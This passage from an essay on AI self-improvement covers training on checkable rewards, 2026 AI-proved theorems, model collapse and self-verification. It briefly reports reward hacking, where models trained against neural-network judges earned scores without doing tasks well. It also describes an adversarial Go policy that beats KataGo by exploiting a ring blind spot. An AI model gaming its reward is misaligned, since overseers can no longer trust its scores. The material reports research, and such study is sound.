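The other difficulty is repetition. AlphaGo Zero could start a new game at any time, but a health assistant may wait months to find out whether one plan worked, and it cannot return the patient to their original condition to try another. A simulated patient would give faster results, but the assistant would then learn what follows from the simulation, including its mistakes. Real-world results come slowly, but unlike games of Go, they can reveal facts that were in no one's data or rules.

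Software lies between the two, because a computer can run a program and its tests in seconds. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) describes a model that improved at repairing code by creating bugs and then fixing them.

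## Language models trained on tasks with checkable answers

A computer can check the answer to a mathematics question even faster than it can test software, because it only has to compare two numbers. Developers now use such checks to train language models further after they have learned to predict text. The model writes many attempts at a task, a separate program scores each one, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It resembles self-play in Go, except that mathematics has no opponent and someone usually has to supply the questions.

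### Sixteen attempts at each question

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The researchers started with a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and gave it questions in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a program could check. They supplied no worked solutions and told the model only to write out its reasoning before its answer.

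The model wrote 16 attempts at each question. Each attempt earned a reward if its final answer was right, and another for keeping to the required format. The training program then compared every attempt with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and all have the correct format. The average accuracy reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one attempt is right, its advantage is 3.9, so a rare success has a larger effect.

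If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 15% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. At a success rate of 0.1%, the chance is 1.6%. So the method needs a model that already succeeds sometimes, and a network with random weights would almost never succeed. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that rewards are especially rare when the subject or the style of reasoning is new to the model.

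DeepSeek ran 10,400 training steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, so the model wrote about 5.3 million attempts. Its average score on the 2024 papers of the AIME, an American competition for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When the model answered each question many times and gave its most common answer, it scored 86.7%, much higher than the average human competitor.

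The attempts also grew longer during training, from hundreds of tokens to thousands. The model increasingly checked its own work and tried other approaches, and it suddenly began to write "wait" much more often. No one had shown it examples of this. Some of the improvement probably came just from having more room to write, since both the length and the score jumped when the researchers doubled the maximum length of an attempt at step 8,200.

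The answers gave the model very little information. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which is at most 10 bits, so 100,000 answers would fit in 125 kilobytes. Researchers still disagree about whether the model worked out the rest of its new skill by trial and error or had already learned it from text.

### What the check can catch

DeepSeek did not use another neural network to judge the reasoning tasks, because a model can learn to earn high scores from such a judge without doing the task well, which is known as reward hacking. When it trained DeepSeek-R1, a version for general use, it did use neural networks to judge tasks such as writing a letter, since no simple program can tell whether a letter is well written. It used these judgements only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning. More steps with them led to reward hacking.

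A model can reach the right number by bad reasoning, and a check on the final answer won't catch this. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system inspired by AlphaZero, trained with a much stricter check, the proof checker Lean, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*).

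According to Nature Asia (2025), the developers automatically translated 80 million mathematical statements into Lean, and AlphaProof learned to prove them by reinforcement learning. Because a statement doesn't include its proof, the proofs had to come largely from the system's own attempts. In 2024 AlphaProof and a geometry program together solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, equivalent to a silver medal. Google DeepMind (2024), announcing the result, attributed existing AI systems' difficulties with mathematics partly to limited training data.

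### Setting its own questions

DeepSeek-R1-Zero and AlphaProof both relied on a stock of questions that could run out. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a language model wrote its own questions. It invented short Python programs and inputs for them, and a computer ran each program to find the output. The model's tasks were to predict the output from the program and the input, to find an input that produces a given output, and to write a program that fits some examples and a short description. For the program-writing task, the computer tested the program on examples that the model had not seen.

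A model that sets its own tasks could earn easy rewards by asking itself what 1 + 1 is. Zhao and colleagues prevented this by rewarding it for each task it set according to how often it then failed:

reward for setting a task = 1 − share of attempts that succeed

The reward was zero if every attempt failed or every attempt succeeded. Otherwise, it was the fraction of attempts that failed, so a task the model solved in one attempt out of eight earned 0.875. As the model improved, tasks that had once earned a reward stopped doing so, and it had to find harder ones. The process started with a single program, which returned its input unchanged.

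The trained models were tested on programming and on mathematics, which the training tasks had not covered. The figures are average scores out of 100.

| Starting model | Mathematics before | Mathematics after | Programming before | Programming after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion weights | 18.8 | 26.5 | 51.2 | 54.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 23.9 | 39.1 | 56.6 | 61.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 20.2 | 43.0 | 60.0 | 63.6 |
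| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 3.4 | 6.8 | 28.5 | 31.6 |

The Qwen model with 7 billion weights averaged 50.4 over both subjects, compared with 48.6 for the best comparable model trained on questions written or selected by people. But people's questions were better for mathematics, where a model trained on 484,000 of them averaged 45.8, against 39.1 for Absolute Zero.

The "zero data" that Zhao and colleagues claim applies only to the reinforcement learning. The starting models had already been trained on an enormous amount of text and code. The gains also depended on the starting model, with Llama improving much less in mathematics than the Qwen models did.

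The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a fixed stock of existing data from data that a model has "earned" through trial and error. P2 is about a fixed stock, whereas Absolute Zero earned its data. That supply would have stopped only if the model could no longer invent a program that it sometimes got wrong.

### Whether the ability was there already

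A month before *Absolute Zero* appeared, several of the same researchers had published a sceptical paper about this kind of training. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether it gives a model new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. They measured this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

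pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that fails a question 99% of the time still has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 independent attempts (1 − 0.99^256).

| Success rate per attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 23% | 64% |
| 1% | 15% | 92% | nearly 100% |
| 10% | 81% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Yue and colleagues found that models trained by reinforcement learning did better than their base models at small k, but that the base models overtook them as k grew. This happened in mathematics, programming and questions about images. On one set of science and mathematics questions, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9% ahead at k = 128. On AIME questions, another trained model started nearly 30% ahead of its base model but fell behind as k grew.

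Training can raise a model's average score on a first attempt while reducing the number of questions it can solve in many attempts. Suppose a base model solves question A in 30% of attempts and question B in 1%. Training raises its success rate on A to 90%, but the model then always tries the approach that worked on A, so it never solves B. The average score on a first attempt rises from 15.5% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each question, the base model solves both about 92% of the time, while the trained model can solve only A.

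The details fit this explanation. The base model could also solve almost every AIME problem that the trained model could solve, and it gave a high probability to the trained model's solutions. In one of the researchers' own training runs, the success rate on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5% with a single attempt but fell with 256 attempts. Raising the trained model's sampling temperature to make its attempts as varied as the base model's did not close the gap.

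### Lucky guesses

The obvious weakness of this evidence is that a model can guess the right answer. A blind guess at an AIME answer is right once in a thousand times (the top row of the table), so 1,024 blind guesses would include the right answer 64% of the time. A model that has worked out that the answer is an even number below 100 needs far fewer guesses to do as well.

To check whether correct answers came from valid reasoning, Yue and colleagues read solutions to the hardest arithmetic questions that the base model had solved, those where fewer than 5% of its attempts succeeded. In 24 of 25, at least one attempt had valid reasoning. The same was true for 5 of 6 AIME questions, leaving out an ambiguous case. They found the same overall pattern in programming, where passing a full set of tests by luck is close to impossible. These are good reasons to think that the base models could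 really solve many of the questions, though the hand-checked sample is small.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, checked the reasoning on a larger scale. They counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were right, and had another language model judge the reasoning. They tested a 32-billion-weight model that Yue and colleagues had also used. By this stricter measure, the trained model scored higher than its base model for every k up to 1,024.

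The judge was a small model trained to reason using DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Wen and colleagues confirmed its reliability with some manual checks, but it may have graded solutions more leniently when they were written in a style like its own. That could have lowered the base model's scores, because base models tend to write less tidy solutions.

Wen and colleagues also proved a theorem about why rewarding right answers improves reasoning. Let α be the chance that correct reasoning leads to the right answer, and β the chance that faulty reasoning does. If α is greater than β, and the groups of attempts are large and include both successes and failures, correct reasoning has a positive advantage on average and faulty reasoning a negative one. For example, if α is 0.9, β is 0.2 and 30% of attempts use correct reasoning, the average reward is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. Correct reasoning then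 has an average advantage of about 1.0 and faulty reasoning about −0.4, even though the reward depends only on the answer.

Yue and colleagues could accept all of this, because the theorem only explains why correct reasoning becomes more common in a model that already produces it in some attempts. It does not explain how a model could arrive at reasoning it had never produced before. Wen and colleagues' measurements are a more serious challenge to Yue and colleagues' position.

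### Longer training and easier first steps

Another reply is that the earlier experiments stopped too soon. ProRL, a 2025 project at Nvidia, trained a model for much longer and on a wider mixture of tasks. According to Wen and colleagues, the ProRL researchers found new patterns of reasoning after training, but acknowledged some loss in pass@k. They suspected that other teams had trained on a single subject, such as mathematics, and stopped before the model had begun to explore properly. Wen and colleagues also cite a study by Chen and others in which the trained model was ahead at every k up to 1,024, with a lasting lead on recent programming questions. Since correct programs are hard to guess, that result conflicts directly with what Yue and colleagues found in programming. Both findings may be right, because the two teams tested different models trained in different ways.

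*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on tasks in a planned order can take a model beyond what its base model can do. Some arithmetic shows why this is plausible. Suppose a question takes five steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. It then solves the whole question once in 100,000 attempts on average, so even 256 attempts would produce a correct answer only about 0.3% of the time, and groups of 16 would almost never produce a reward. But the model can practise the steps separately, where one attempt in ten earns a reward. If practice raises its success rate on each step to 90%, it will solve the whole question 59% of the time.

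Whether the ability to solve that question was "already there" depends partly on the definition. The base model could already do every step, and would eventually have combined them by chance. Yue and colleagues note that, given an astronomically large number of attempts, even a program that chose tokens at random would write a correct solution. They therefore limited the number of attempts to practical values, such as 128 or 1,024. That is sensible, but by this standard a model can gain a new ability by combining old ones.

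Yue and colleagues did find that one kind of training, imitating long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, kept a model ahead of its base model at every k. This is consistent with P1, because the new ability came from new data. But DeepSeek-R1 had become good at reasoning partly through reinforcement learning, so its solutions may have contained something that trial and error had produced. They may also have reflected only what a much larger base model had learned from text.

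The sceptical view supports P1 more than P2. If the base model could already do everything the trained model can, then the trained model's competence came from the text. But P2 is the claim that further training adds nothing, and raising the chance of success from 1% to 60% is a large gain for anyone who asks a question only once. There is also plenty of room for such gains. Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, and with each one, the trained model's score on a single attempt was still more than 40 points below what its base model could reach in 256 attempts.

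### The mathematics of 2026

Open problems are a much harder test than old competition problems, because no text contains their solutions. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 AI-generated results on open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the results solve the whole problem and another 27% solve special cases. Of the 372 results, 42% have a complete Lean certificate. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

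OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on roughly one in eleven. Leech and colleagues estimate that the computation for each result cost between $100 and $1,000. Where a proof checker can pick out the attempt that works, pass@k is the figure that matters in practice, because one correct proof of a famous conjecture is worth having even if 255 other attempts fail.

The release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that, for a wide range of optimisation problems, beating the standard approximate method even slightly is as hard as the hardest problems in NP. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) quotes messages from his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She complained that the paper was almost unreadable and mentioned earlier work without explaining why it applied,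 but she wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test".

A code here is a way of writing a short message as a very long string, so that a test can tell whether the string is genuine by reading only a few places. Proofs in this area depend heavily on finding a suitable code. Moshkovitz recognised neither of the two standard codes, the long code and the short code, and called what she saw "some alien craziness". She still thought a proof using a more natural code might exist.

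Another result in the same release answers a question that Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked in 2007, which was whether a quantum computer could carry out any operation efficiently if it could consult the right table of yes-or-no answers. The new proof shows that it could. Aaronson says most researchers expected the opposite, so a system that could only repeat experts' views would have given the wrong answer.

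In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which is about functions closely connected to the prime numbers. The proof takes up 17.4 million lines of Lean (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). A few days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of Valiant's conjecture on the same day. That conjecture compares two similar-looking formulas for a grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. A computer can work out the determinant with relatively few additions and multiplications, and the conjecture is that the permanent always needs far more. Anthropic's proof establishes a higher minimum number of operations than OpenAI's (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*).

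In early December, djbinder (2026) wrote in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that the best AI systems had recently become superhuman at solving open problems. Within a few months, AI alone or people with heavy AI assistance had solved dozens of them. Leech and colleagues counted 78 counterexamples among the 372 results in OpenAI's October release, or 21%, so most of the results were not lucky finds of a single counterexample.

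### What the proofs mean for P1

If P1 means that a model can only reproduce or recombine solutions that people have written down, mathematical results from 2026 refute it. There is now plenty of evidence that models can find solutions beyond those of human experts, although Zhang and colleagues said that their chess networks, which outplayed their teachers, gave none.

One can still say, as a weaker version of P1, that the models' knowledge came from data, provided that "knowledge" excludes everything they worked out from it. A theorem follows from its axioms, so a proof adds no information in the sense of the data processing inequality. The models had also learned the definitions, the conjectures and most of their techniques from human papers. Human researchers were making progress on the same problems, too. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that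 three computer scientists rushed to publish their own milestone when they heard rumours of the AI proof.

Readers also cannot tell from the proofs how much reinforcement learning contributed. Between 2024 and 2026, companies used more computing power and more data, changed their training methods and let models work on a problem for longer. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the 372 results, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell these causes apart. A better-controlled experiment would start with two copies of one base model and train only one by reinforcement learning. Both would then work on the same open problems with the same number of attempts and the same proof checker.

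Even without that experiment, it is hard to believe that a base model already contained the proofs in the sense Yue and colleagues meant. They allowed about a thousand attempts at questions that take roughly a page to answer. A model that has only learned to predict text would be very unlikely to write 17.4 million correct lines in a thousand attempts. Something added after text-prediction training made the proofs possible, whether reinforcement learning, a longer search, constant feedback from Lean or the people directing the work.

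The mathematics results do not test P2 either, because nobody has shown that the companies' models had exhausted their training data, and the companies did not hold that data fixed.

### Improvement with losses

If trained models can do research-level mathematics, they might also do the research that produces better models. Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, accepts that this is happening but doubts that it will become a runaway process. He argues that this would require models to keep producing better models, each generation to bring a larger gain than the one before, and no friction to build up. Lambert expects friction to keep all three conditions from being met. In his view, adding more computing power and AI agents to a problem also adds repetition and waste.

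Lambert's first example of friction is that the research AI agents can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as the loss on a test, but a model with a lower loss is not necessarily more useful. A developer has to improve many qualities at once without damaging others. Lambert says the best researchers are the ones who can make many ideas work together. He estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance.

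The evidence on AI research since he wrote this in March 2026 mostly supports him. Agents made good progress when Prime Intellect gave them one number to improve, but did much worse when Epoch AI asked them to invent a training method. The mathematical results surprised almost everyone, but they do not contradict him, because a proof checker provides the kind of single, clear signal he thinks agents can work with.

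Lambert predicts that progress over the next few years will look "more linear than exponential". This gives little support to the view that improvement must stop. McDermott's series of gains stayed below a ceiling because each gain was a fixed fraction of the one before. Linear progress adds about the same amount every year, so it would not level off towards a ceiling while it lasted.

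## Training on a model's own output

The best evidence for P2 comes from experiments in which a model trains on its own output without outside correction. The model can generate unlimited text, but each new model tends to be worse than the one before, which researchers call model collapse.

### How rare cases vanish

Suppose a program learns how common different birds are in a town from 100 sightings, of which 90 are sparrows, 9 are robins and 1 is a hoopoe. It then uses these proportions to generate 100 imaginary sightings. A second program learns only from the imaginary sightings and generates 100 more, and so on.

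A case with probability q is missing from a sample of M with probability (1 − q)^M. For the hoopoe, this is 0.99^100, or 37%. If no hoopoe appears, the second program estimates the hoopoe's share as zero, and no later program can generate one. If two appear, the estimate rises to 2%, but hoopoes can still disappear in the next round. The chance that they have disappeared is 53% after two rounds and over 80% after ten.

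The same thing eventually happens to all the species but one. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) show that a case's chance of being the survivor equals its original share, so there is a 1% chance that the programs end up generating only hoopoes. Larger samples slow this down. On average, the chance that two random sightings show different species halves every 69 rounds with 100 sightings per round, and about every 6,900 rounds with 10,000. Biologists call this process genetic drift, and it removes variety from a closed flock even if nobody chooses which animals breed.

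Unlike the bird programs, which copy their samples exactly, a neural network adds errors of its own, because it may be unable to represent the true pattern or training may fail to find the best weights. The usual ways of generating text also favour likely words, which removes rare ones faster.

Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of language models, each on the previous one's output. They started with a model with 125 million weights and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write a continuation of each block, producing an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset and repeated the process for nine generations. The first model had a perplexity of 34 on real articles. When later generations trained without any of the original text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points.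 Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, performance fell only slightly.

### Keeping the original data

Developers rarely throw away their old data when they collect more. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) therefore compared adding to the old data with replacing it in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* They trained small language models on 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. They then had each model write a new set of stories as large as the original, and trained a new network from random weights on either the new set alone or all the sets so far.

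The loss on unseen stories rose over successive rounds when the new stories replaced the old ones, but it stayed the same or fell when the researchers added them to all the earlier stories. The falls may only reflect longer training, since each model made one pass through a dataset that grew every round. Dataset size does not explain why replacing the stories did harm, because models trained on equally large sets of purely generated stories also got worse, though more slowly.

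GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so a fixed set of examples was enough to protect these models, even without human authorship.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed why in a simpler case, linear models, which predict a number from a weighted sum of inputs. They worked out how the squared error grows when each model is trained on the previous one's predictions. If new data replaces old, every round adds the same amount of error. If the data accumulates, the batch added in round n is only 1/n of the total, so it adds only about 1/n² as much. The table gives the total error as a multiple of the first model's.

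| Data for the next model | Error added in round n | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the latest output | 1 | 10 | 100 | none |
| Only generated data, but n times as much | 1/n | 2.9 | 5.2 | none |
| Original data and all output so far | at most 1/n² | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 |

Keeping the original data therefore stops the decline, but in this analysis it does not make any later model better than the first. It worked less well for pictures. The error of a network that generates faces kept rising even when the data accumulated, though much more slowly. The faces still varied in major ways, such as between men and women, but glasses and other accessories seemed to disappear.

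Some results look worse than this. *ForTIFAI* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Dohmatob and others in which as little as 1% synthetic data caused collapse, and larger models or datasets did not reliably prevent it. Researchers use "collapse" for different things, though. An error can stay below a ceiling, as Gerstgrasser and colleagues found, and still fail to shrink as the dataset grows. That failure to shrink is close to what P2 describes.

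### Slowing the decline

Once people publish a model's text on the web, developers can't easily separate it from human writing. *ForTIFAI*, which appears to be the preprint of a 2026 study in *npj Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a remedy that doesn't require them to. A model gives much higher probabilities to words in its own text than to words in text it has not seen. The method therefore sets the loss to zero for every token that the model already gives a probability above 0.9, so that training concentrates on less predictable tokens.

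They tested this over six stages. At each stage, the latest model rewrote all the earlier data, and the researchers added one new batch of human text. In the main test, a model had to choose between a true and a false continuation of a passage from its training data. Guessing would score 50%, and the researchers counted anything below 75% as failure. A model with a billion weights failed between the first and second rounds of rewriting with the usual loss, and after three rounds with the new loss.

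The claim that models can tolerate 2.3 times as much synthetic data comes from this, so the figure is rough, and the paper's own conclusion gives 1.7. The method also helps when there is no synthetic data. On Wikipedia text, its average lead over the usual loss was 1.9 points before any rewriting and 1.7 points after five rounds. So it may simply be a better way to train these models, which would count against P3 but be little evidence about collapse.

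A little outside data may do more. King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) reports that researchers believe as little as one data point from the outside world could prevent collapse in all cases. If one of the 100 sightings in every round is new and real, the bird programs keep about two thirds of the original variety on average, however many rounds they run. Without that sighting, they eventually lose all the variety. Even with it, they do worse than if they had kept the first estimate and generated nothing.

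### Generating and judging

A model might do better than this if it could sort its own output and train only on the good part. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much that can help. They call the benefit the generation-verification gap:

gap = average score of the answers the judge keeps − average score of all the answers

Suppose a model gets 60% of questions right. When it judges its own answers, it accepts 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Of the accepted answers, 0.48/(0.48 + 0.16) = 75% are right, a gap of 15 points over the model's original accuracy. A model that learned to imitate the accepted answers perfectly would score 75%. If the judge accepted 80% of both kinds, the gap would be zero. If it accepted wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones, training on the accepted answers would make the model worse.

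Filtering a model's answers with a judge raises their accuracy if the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. The judge doesn't have to be more accurate than the answers. Suppose a model is right 99% of the time, and its judge accepts 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. The judge is correct only about 90% of the time, but 99.4% of the answers it accepts are right. People often say that a model can improve itself only if it judges answers better than it produces them, which is therefore only roughly right.

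Song and colleagues tested base models from several families on mathematics questions. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and then judged each answer once. For the smallest models, and for Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, the gap was zero or negative with nearly every judging method, even though these models got some questions right. For larger models, the gap was positive when they wrote out their reasoning before giving a score. With that method, the gap as a share of the improvement still possible also grew with the computation used in training. Most models could not improve themselves on questions that mainly required recalling facts, which makes sense because a model that can't produce the correct date usually can't recognise it either.

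When the researchers repeated the process, the gap fell to about zero within a few rounds, and larger models levelled off as quickly as smaller ones. The answers also became less varied.

The example suggests why the improvement stops so soon. If the judge made new, random mistakes each time, a second round would raise the accuracy from 75% to 86%, and further rounds would bring it close to 100%. But if the judge always accepts the same wrong answers, those that survive the first round will also survive the second, so the gap is then zero and the model stays at 75%. Real judges probably fall between these two cases, since a model that misunderstands a rule will tend to make the same mistake in answering and in judging.

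More recent evidence fits this pattern. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews systems that revise their own answers, instructions or code, and concludes that most of them level off quickly. Models that try to correct their reasoning without outside feedback often do worse after revising it. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites parts of its own code, relies on external tests to decide which changes to keep. The paper hypothesizes that a system may need a usable description of its own workings to keep improving entirely by itself. This would be a version of P3 in which the system has to supply the explanation, but it does not apply to systems that can use an outside test.

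Filtering a model's output may prevent collapse even where it can't improve the model. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*, show mathematically that errors can grow exponentially without enough real data, and that a model can prevent this by filtering its output according to its own confidence. But biased selection can make collapse happen faster, as it did in work by Qiao and others cited in *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026). Low temperatures can also speed up the decline. They helped chess networks outplay the people they had learned from, but when Gerstgrasser and colleagues replaced old stories with newly generated ones, the models got worse more quickly at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1.

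### Learning from related documents

Training on its own text can also improve a model, even if nothing judges the text, provided that writing it brings out something ordinary training misses. In ordinary training, a language model learns to predict each word mostly from earlier words in the same document. It gets little direct practice in relating a news report about a flood to an encyclopaedia article about the river, although the two have a lot in common.

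Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining, a method in Zitong Yang's Stanford thesis, uses these relations in three steps:

1. A program searches the training data for pairs of documents on related subjects.
2. The model trains to write the second document of a pair when it sees the first.
3. The model writes new documents based on the existing ones, and a model trains on the old and new text together.

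To write the river article from the news report, the model has to work out what the two share and present it differently. The new documents can therefore be more than rewordings of the old ones.

Yang (2026) reports in *Continually Self-Improving AI* that a model with a fixed amount of human text can improve its basic language abilities by training on documents it writes itself. No stronger model writes any of these documents, so the improvement can't come from a teacher that knows more. Longer training is also unlikely to explain it, because the models compared used equal computation.

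This is a counterexample to the idea that a model's own text can only preserve or damage what it has learned. It is consistent with the data processing inequality, because the relations were already in the original documents and the extra computation made them easier to learn. Yang did change the training method, as a defender of P2 could point out, but then P3 has to rule out that change, and documents can be paired up without anyone explaining the model's weights.

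### Output that software can check

A stronger way to correct a model's output is to test it with a program. In *Generating Special Triangulations with Transformers*, Arnal, Yip and colleagues (2026) did this for a geometry problem. A triangulation cuts a shape into triangle-like pieces that fit together exactly, as either diagonal cuts a square into two triangles. For certain four-dimensional shapes, string theorists need triangulations that meet three further conditions. These triangulations describe possible forms for the extra dimensions in their theory. Without special software, a human expert would typically take hours to find one for even a small shape.

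Arnal and colleagues trained a network with about 120 million weights on known triangulations, without specifying the conditions that valid ones must meet. In one experiment, they gave it at most five examples per shape. After some training, the network generated new triangulations for the same shapes, and a program checked whether they met the conditions. The researchers added the valid ones to the training data, trained the network again, and repeated this until it stopped improving.

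They then tested the networks on shapes absent from the training data. The self-improved networks found up to 229% more valid triangulations than networks trained only on the initial examples. The latter had trained until they stopped improving, so their data was exhausted in the sense that P2 requires. The extra triangulations also seemed to be spread across the possible ones in the right proportions, with no sign of the narrowing seen in model collapse.

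For the most complex shapes, however, the self-improved networks still did worse than networks that had started with far more examples, mainly because they failed on some shapes altogether. Arnal and colleagues suggest that certain shapes may require a minimum amount of initial data. If a network never proposes a valid triangulation of some kind of shape, the checking program has nothing to keep. Reinforcement learning on mathematics questions likewise stops when every attempt fails.

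In *CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026), a language model writes the problems as well. These are questions about cause and effect, such as how large a tumour would have been if a patient had taken a certain drug. Real data don't contain the answer, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. But if a short program describes how each quantity affects the others, a computer can find the answer by changing one quantity and running the program again.

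Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion weights, wrote 180 of these programs. It built each one a variable at a time and gave the variables meaningless four-letter names, so that prior knowledge of medicine or physics wouldn't help. It then tried to answer questions about the programs and trained only on its correct solutions. It clearly improved on programs it had not seen, by about as much as when GPT-5, a much stronger model, wrote the training programs.

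Astorga and colleagues describe this as "one-step bootstrapping". They did not have the improved model write better programs for another round, so the experiment can't show whether the gains would continue. Adding more questions kept helping within the range they tested. They expect the limit to depend on the model's size and how varied its programs are.

### With and without an outside check

In another experiment, Song and colleagues had one model judge another's answers. A more capable judge produced a larger gap on the same answers. This suggests that the quality of the correction at least partly limits how much a model can improve.

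Unlike a model judging its own output, a program that checks triangulations never accepts an invalid one, however often the network produces it, so repeated rounds can't build up the same mistake. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose answers were checked in a similar way, kept improving over thousands of training steps, while the models that Song and colleagues tested relied on their own judgement and levelled off within a few rounds.

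The evidence therefore supports a narrower version of P2. Training on a model's own output tends to stop helping soon, and may do harm, if the original data is exhausted, the training method stays the same, and nothing outside the model corrects the output. The triangulation program provides that outside correction without any information about the network's weights.

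## What explanation adds when it is available

The network that learned to generate triangulations and the digit reader both improved although nobody could explain their weights. A defender of P3 could still make the weaker claim that an explanation, though not required, makes improvement more reliable or lets it take fewer resources. Go programs are a good test of this claim because they have a fault that researchers only partly understand and have spent years trying to repair.

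### A blind spot in Go programs

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learns by self-play much as AlphaZero did. By 2022 it was far stronger than any human player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second network to beat it. This network started from random weights, played against a frozen copy of KataGo, and learned only from its own moves. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

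When KataGo played without search, the first opponent won by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead on points. The researchers added a rule against premature passing and trained another opponent. This one won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million simulations per move, which take over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the opponent took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

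The opponent is so bad at ordinary Go that it loses to amateurs. In Go, a player captures a group of connected stones by filling all the empty points it touches, called its liberties. The opponent's trick is to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then surround the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often lowers that estimate only one move before it loses the ring.

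Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the trick by studying the opponent's games. Without help from a computer, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on an online server. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage.

### How well anyone understood the cause

KataGo's creator, David Wu, proposed an explanation in the online discussion *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network was convolutional, so information about a stone could only spread from neighbour to neighbour, layer by layer. Wu suspected that the network counts liberties by passing running totals along connected stones. This works for a line of stones, but in a ring the totals can travel all the way round and the network may count them again. A ring with 6 liberties might then look as safe as one with 12 or 18. The network could avoid this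 by tracking which stones it had already counted, but that is harder to learn, and Wu estimated that such rings matter in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games.

He had some evidence for this. When he edited a position to break the ring, the misjudgement usually disappeared, even if the stones inside were still surrounded. He was more than 70% confident that the explanation was broadly right.

Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a closed ring and one with a broken ring. The activity was similar in layer 25 but differed strongly in a few places in layer 26. Training KataGo on ring positions changed its activity in much the same places. This gave them some idea of where the fault was, but not of what calculation went wrong. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a study of a similar program called Leela Zero, also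 left that question open.

### Attempts at a repair

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from ring positions, and later raised this to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023 the existing opponent lost all 50 test games, even though KataGo ran only 32 simulations per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the opponent further against the new network, it won 47% of games when KataGo ran 4,096 per move.

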